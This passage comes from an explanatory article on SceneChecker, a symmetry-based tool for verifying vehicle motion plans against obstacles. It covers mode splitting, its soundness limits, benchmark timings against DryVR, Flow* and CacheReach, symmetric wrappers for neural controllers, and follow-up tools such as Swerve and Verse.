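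To split a mode, Sibai and colleagues divide its segments in half, give each half its own mode, and recompute the guards, resets and obstacles. They prove that the new automaton includes every run of the original and that the previous abstract automaton includes every run of the new one. A split can therefore remove impossible runs but never real ones. Removing a false alarm may take several splits, however, because the method divides the segments without checking which ones caused it.

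### Six segments, two modes

Sibai and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that follows a six-segment plan past one rectangular obstacle. Only the last five segments have the same length, so merging segments that match under translation and rotation leaves two abstract modes.

The rectangular obstacle is in a different place relative to each segment, so the mode for the first segment has one copy of it and the mode for the other five segments has five. On the first attempt, the reachable set of the second mode intersects one of its five copies.

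Since that mode stands for five segments, SceneChecker splits it. The automaton now has three modes. The two new ones look the same on a map because both represent a segment of the same length along the same axis, but each has its own guards and resets and only some of the five obstacles. On the second attempt, no reachable set touches an obstacle, and the tool returns "safe". The two attempts needed only four calls to the subroutine in total.

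### When a "safe" answer is correct

The soundness theorem depends on the maps in the dynamics file being true symmetries, but SceneChecker does not check that they are. Sibai and colleagues checked the condition on $f$ by hand for their own experiments. A user who supplies rotations for a car in a steady crosswind may get a false "safe" result. Real vehicles are never perfectly symmetric, and Sibai and colleagues leave handling small deviations to future work.

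A "safe" answer is also only as reliable as the subroutine. If one of DryVR's learned bounds fails, the error may affect hundreds of segments, because merging can make them share a single reachable set.

### Does merging ever lose a proof?

Sibai and colleagues describe their algorithm as lossless, meaning that SceneChecker can prove a plan safe whenever the same procedure can do so without merging. This is less obvious than soundness, because merging enlarges the reachable sets.

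In principle, repeated splitting removes all the error from merging. Each split adds one mode, so for a plan with $N$ segments, every mode stands for a single segment after at most $N-1$ splits. The tool can give up before then, but only when every mode on the current branch already stands for one segment. The guards and resets on that branch are those of the original plan in new coordinates, so the procedure without merging should have the same problem.

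In practice there are exceptions. After all the splits, SceneChecker still works in relative coordinates, and its subroutine returns boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has twice the square's area. Sibai's version of the six-segment example likewise puts a new box around each rotated obstacle. The extra space could cause a false alarm that wouldn't occur in the original coordinates, although rotation can also make boxes fit better. Translations don't have this problem. DryVR's random sampling can also change the outcome from one run to the next, and a proof that exists in principle may take too long to find.

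### Why SceneChecker never answers "unsafe"

Even when every mode represents a single segment, an overlap with an obstacle is inconclusive, because the subroutine and the guard intersections still add error. Showing that a plan is unsafe would require a counterexample, a specific run that ends in a collision, but SceneChecker computes only sets. It therefore returns "unknown", usually after many splits if the plan is unsafe.

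In his thesis, Sibai designs a more powerful algorithm that could give a definite "unsafe". It takes a single abstract run that hits an obstacle and tries to translate it back, piece by piece, into a run on real segments. At every switch, it checks that the two segments are consecutive in the plan, that the vehicle is inside the guard, and that the next piece starts where the reset allows. At the end, it checks that the vehicle has hit an obstacle that belongs to its last segment. Because symmetry maps do not approximate the motion, a run that passes all these checks ends in a real collision in the model.

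If no translation works, the algorithm splits modes so that the same false alarm cannot come back. Sibai expects this to be faster than SceneChecker's method, which may need several splits to remove one false alarm. But SceneChecker's single splits may leave fewer modes to analyze. Sibai had not built the stronger version into the tool, which would also need a subroutine that produces individual runs. He suggests using DryVR or C2E2, a related tool, for this, since both already simulate individual runs.

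## SceneChecker's measured speedups and limits

Sibai and colleagues tested SceneChecker on a car, whose state is its position and heading, and a quadrotor, whose state is its position and velocity in three dimensions. They set up four two-dimensional scenarios, S1 to S4, and one three-dimensional scenario, S5. In each, they chose the goals and used a randomised planner to generate the segments. The plans range from six to 520 segments. S4 has two versions, S4.a and S4.b, which share a plan, but S4.b has more obstacles. S5 is S2 with waypoints at different heights.

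Each vehicle had two controllers, a neural network and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which corrects an error according to its size and how fast it is changing. The group used an eight-core desktop computer and stopped any run that took longer than 120 minutes.

All the scenarios are safe for both vehicles, so the tests measure how quickly SceneChecker proves that a plan is safe, but not how it handles a plan that leads to a crash.

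The segment counts also need care because, as Sibai explains in an appendix to his thesis, the group cut long segments into equal pieces at most three units long so that more of them would match. One plan grew from 48 segments to 140. Cutting barely changed the running time of an analysis without symmetry (37.12 minutes before, 36.45 after), and Sibai writes that the other runs without symmetry used the uncut plans.

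### Times with the PD controllers

The table gives total times in minutes for seven of the ten scenarios. The last two columns count SceneChecker's mode splits and its calls to the reachability subroutine.

| Scenario | Segments | DryVR alone | SceneChecker with DryVR | Flow* alone | SceneChecker with Flow* | Splits | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car S2 | 140 | 10.57 | 0.65 | 17.52 | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
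| Car S3 | 458 | 71.41 | 4.24 | 73.06 | 4.34 | 0 | 1 |
| Car S4.a | 520 | 94.62 | 4.37 | 61.53 | 4.96 | 2 | 7 |
| Car S4.b | 520 | 96.02 | 8.69 | 60.67 | 31.73 | 10 | 39 |
| Quadrotor S1 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 30.17 | 14.13 | 1 | 4 |
| Quadrotor S2 | 140 | 4.97 | 0.88 | over 120 | 12.62 | 0 | 1 |
| Quadrotor S5 | 188 | 8.03 | 3.04 | over 120 | over 120 | 0 | 36 (DryVR) |

SceneChecker was faster in all 16 comparisons in which both programs finished, by factors from 1.9 to 22. On three quadrotor plans, Flow* alone ran out of time, but SceneChecker finished using Flow* as its subroutine. On the six-segment plan, Flow* alone took about five minutes per segment. At that pace it would finish only 24 segments in two hours.

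The CAV paper reports an average speedup of 14 times, and Sibai's thesis repeats the figure, but neither shows how it was calculated. The plain average of the 16 ratios is about 11, and dividing the summed times gives about 7. In the abstract of an earlier preprint, from March 2021, Sibai and colleagues reported a speedup of 20 times. The preprint's introduction and the tool's University of Illinois website both say "up to" 20 times, so 20 is roughly the best case.

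The quadrotor gained least from SceneChecker on S5, where the segments climb and descend. Rotating a plan about the vertical axis leaves the quadrotor's motion unchanged, but tilting it changes the direction of gravity relative to the segment. Segments with different slopes therefore cannot share a mode, and SceneChecker had to make 36 calls. These took 0.85 minutes in total with DryVR. A single Flow* call had taken 3.38 minutes on S2, and at that rate 36 calls would have exceeded the two-hour limit even if none had stalled. Sibai and colleagues report that one Flow* call timed out.

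### Where the time goes

On car S3, SceneChecker computed a single reachable set and used it for all 458 segments. Every switch must therefore have led back into the starting set the tool had already covered.

That one call took 0.04 of the 4.24 minutes. Sibai and colleagues do not break down the remaining 99%, but it probably went into transforming each segment's guards and obstacles and comparing sets. Flow* took nearly three times as long as DryVR for its single call, but the total rose by only six seconds, so a faster subroutine would hardly help here.

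To measure how much of the speedup came from merging, the group ran SceneChecker without it on three plans for the neural quadrotor. These runs took 10.5, 130.95 and 74.15 minutes, while DryVR alone took 5.22, 52.56 and 61.31 minutes. SceneChecker without merging was therefore slower than DryVR by a factor of up to 2.5, and merging has to recover that time before SceneChecker becomes faster. On the third plan, merging cut SceneChecker's time from 74.15 minutes to 5.34, well below DryVR's 61.31.

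Extra obstacles slowed SceneChecker more than they slowed the other tools. DryVR alone took about the same time on S4.a and S4.b, since the vehicle moves the same way in both. From S4.a to S4.b, SceneChecker's time doubled with DryVR and rose more than sixfold with Flow*. The extra obstacles caused more false alarms, and so more splits and restarts. Flow* accounted for only 2.83 of the 31.73 minutes on S4.b. SceneChecker called Flow* 39 times, as often as it called DryVR, so the other work must have been slower, perhaps because Flow* returned more boxes to compare with the obstacles.

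### Making a neural controller symmetric

The physics of a car or quadrotor is symmetric, but a neural network may not steer it symmetrically. The quadrotor's network came from the paper on Verisig, another verification tool. It has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and picks one of eight commands, each a combination of pitch, roll and thrust. Its input is the difference between the quadrotor's state and the state it should be in, so moving the quadrotor and its whole plan sideways together doesn't change the command.

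Rotation is different. The quadrotor accelerates according to

$$\dot v_x=g\tan(\text{pitch}),\qquad \dot v_y=-g\tan(\text{roll}),\qquad \dot v_z=\text{thrust}-g,$$

and if the plan turns by some angle, the horizontal acceleration should turn by the same angle. Nothing in the network's training guarantees this. In the extended version of the paper, Sibai and colleagues give an example in which it does not happen.

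Their remedy is to wrap the network in the symmetry map. Let $h(x,p)$ be the network's command in state $x$ on segment $p$, and let $\beta_p$ be the change in the command that matches $\gamma_p$. The new controller is

$$h'(x,p)=\beta_p^{-1}\big(h(\gamma_p(x),\rho_p(p))\big).$$

If a quadrotor is one unit to the right of a northbound segment, the wrapper gives the network the state of a quadrotor one unit to the right of an eastbound segment. The network outputs a command for that state, and the wrapper rotates the resulting horizontal acceleration back by 90 degrees.

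On the representative segment the maps change nothing, so $h'$ equals $h$ there. It follows that

$$\beta_p(h'(x,p))=h(\gamma_p(x),\rho_p(p))=h'(\gamma_p(x),\rho_p(p)),$$

which means that transforming the state and the segment transforms the command to match. The physics must have the same property. If $\dot x=F(x,u)$ describes the vehicle under command $u$, then

$$\frac{\partial\gamma_p}{\partial x}F(x,u)=F(\gamma_p(x),\beta_p(u))$$

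has to hold for every state and command. The two properties together give the symmetry condition for the vehicle and its controller combined.

The wrapper changes the controller, so a "safe" result applies only to a quadrotor that flies with the wrapper installed. Sibai and colleagues regard the change as an improvement, because it is hard to justify a controller that flies differently when heading north than when heading east. Their theorem also assumes that the command varies continuously with the state, which is not strictly true of a network that picks one of eight commands.

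The car's network, which is easier to handle, has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and receives the car's orientation relative to the segment.

The group used only DryVR for the neural controllers, so these results have only a probabilistic guarantee. They had tried tools made for neural networks, but Verisig took about half an hour or more on quadrotor plans with fewer than five segments, and NNV returned reachable sets too large to be useful.

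### Translation alone or with rotation

Sibai and colleagues measured the trade-off between fewer modes and more false alarms on the neural quadrotor:

| Plan | Symmetry | Modes at start | Modes at end | Calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | translation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1.38 |
| S2 | with rotation | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3.55 |
| S3 | translation | 7 | 11 | 29 | 16.88 |
| S3 | with rotation | 1 | 6 | 15 | 12.70 |
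| S4 | translation | 7 | 7 | 13 | 5.34 |
| S4 | with rotation | 1 | 5 | 11 | 7.43 |

On S4, translation alone needed two more calls but was faster, because it proved the plan safe at the first attempt. With rotation, the tool had to split four times and restart each time. On S3, both versions needed splits, and translation alone took longer. It ended with 11 modes and 58 edges to search, compared with 6 modes and 16 edges with rotation. These results give no simple rule for choosing between the two, so it may be practical to try both.

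Steadier vehicles need fewer splits because their reachable sets stay narrow. With rotation, the PD-controlled car needed two splits on S4.a, while the neural-network-controlled car needed nine on S4, where verification took 11.25 minutes.

The neural car's time also differed a lot between versions of the paper. In the March 2021 preprint it was 36.66 minutes, with ten splits and 68 calls, compared with nine splits and 47 calls in the final paper. The group does not explain the difference. DryVR's random sampling may have caused it, or the group may have changed the program. They fixed the random seed for the final paper and write that averaged results on the tool's website are close. But the website's table now has exactly the same numbers as the paper, so it doesn't show how much the times vary from run to run.

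### SceneChecker against CacheReach

The largest gap between the group's two tools, CacheReach and SceneChecker, was on car S2. CacheReach took 19.92 minutes with DryVR and 30.95 with Flow*, while SceneChecker took less than a minute with either. On S3 and S4.a, SceneChecker was about four to seven times as fast as CacheReach. CacheReach also had the easier task because it accepts only a single path, so the researchers gave it the longest path in each plan and gave SceneChecker the whole plan.

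On S2, CacheReach was even slower than DryVR or Flow* alone, although both analyzed the whole plan. Using DryVR, CacheReach computed 424 reachable sets for one path through a plan of 140 segments. Its grid is at least part of the reason, because CacheReach may compute tubes for several cells where SceneChecker computes one.

CacheReach was also less accurate. With Flow*, it raised false alarms on car scenarios S1 and S4.b, which Sibai and colleagues attribute to the error that caching adds. S4.b was the only car scenario in which CacheReach finished sooner than SceneChecker (26.07 minutes against 31.73), but it did not prove the scenario safe.

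The CAV paper lists every CacheReach run on the quadrotor as timed out. Sibai writes in his thesis that the version with DryVR stopped with an error, so those runs are poor evidence of its speed.

### Plans that do not suit the method

SceneChecker depends on plans with few distinct segment lengths. A planner that places waypoints freely may give almost every segment a different length, and then no segments merge until someone splits them. The test plans were very regular. Translation alone merges two segments only if they have the same length and direction, so the plan whose 520 segments reduced to seven modes must have used very few directions.

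The user can avoid the dependence on length by using waypoints as modes, but this allows only translation symmetry. SceneChecker also accepts sequences of segments as modes.

SceneChecker probably performs worst on unsafe plans, because it may make many splits before returning "unknown". Using DryVR, SceneChecker took 4.3 minutes longer on S4.b than on S4.a and needed eight more splits, or about half a minute per split. At that rate, fully splitting a plan of 520 segments would take more than four hours, whereas DryVR alone analyzed all of S4.b in 96 minutes. SceneChecker may return "unknown" well before the last split, but Sibai and colleagues published no timings for unsafe plans.

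The obstacles must also be stationary. A merged mode represents segments that the vehicle follows at different times, and a moving obstacle would be in a different place each time. Sibai and colleagues list moving obstacles and interacting vehicles as future work, along with other symmetries such as swapping identical vehicles.

### Later work with several vehicles

Yangge Li, a co-author of SceneChecker, presents Swerve in *Software tools for scenario verification of autonomous systems exploiting dynamical symmetries* (2021). Swerve runs on a remote server and checks the plans of vehicles while they move independently in a shared workspace. Nobody knows the whole plan in advance, so Swerve can't merge it beforehand and instead stores and reuses reachable sets, as CacheReach does. Symmetry and caching together made the server respond 16 times faster on average.

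Sibai's thesis also uses symmetry when vehicles do react to each other, though for testing instead of proof. In these tests, a collision-avoidance system sends instructions to the aircraft once a second. Between instructions, each aircraft moves independently of the others, so a program can store one second of simulated flight and reuse it, shifted or rotated, for another aircraft or another test. This saved up to 27% of the simulation steps in one set of tests. A second version, which steers a single simulated aircraft through the situations that all the tests need, saved up to 65% in another set. The program rounds each situation to the nearest point on a grid before looking it up, so the reused flights are approximations.

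*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), which Mitra co-wrote, deals with interacting vehicles. Each vehicle observes the others through sensors and can change its mode in response, for example by changing lanes. The Verse program follows only the combinations of modes that the vehicles can reach, and it verified a scenario with seven cars and 37 such combinations in 90 seconds. The method does not use symmetry, and its reachable sets get looser as vehicles are added. In a line of braking vehicles whose true smallest gap was at least 11.5 metres, Verse could guarantee a gap of 11.13 metres for two vehicles but only 4.26 metres for four. It also allows vehicles to influence each other only when they change modes, so it cannot model a car that continuously adjusts its speed to the car ahead.
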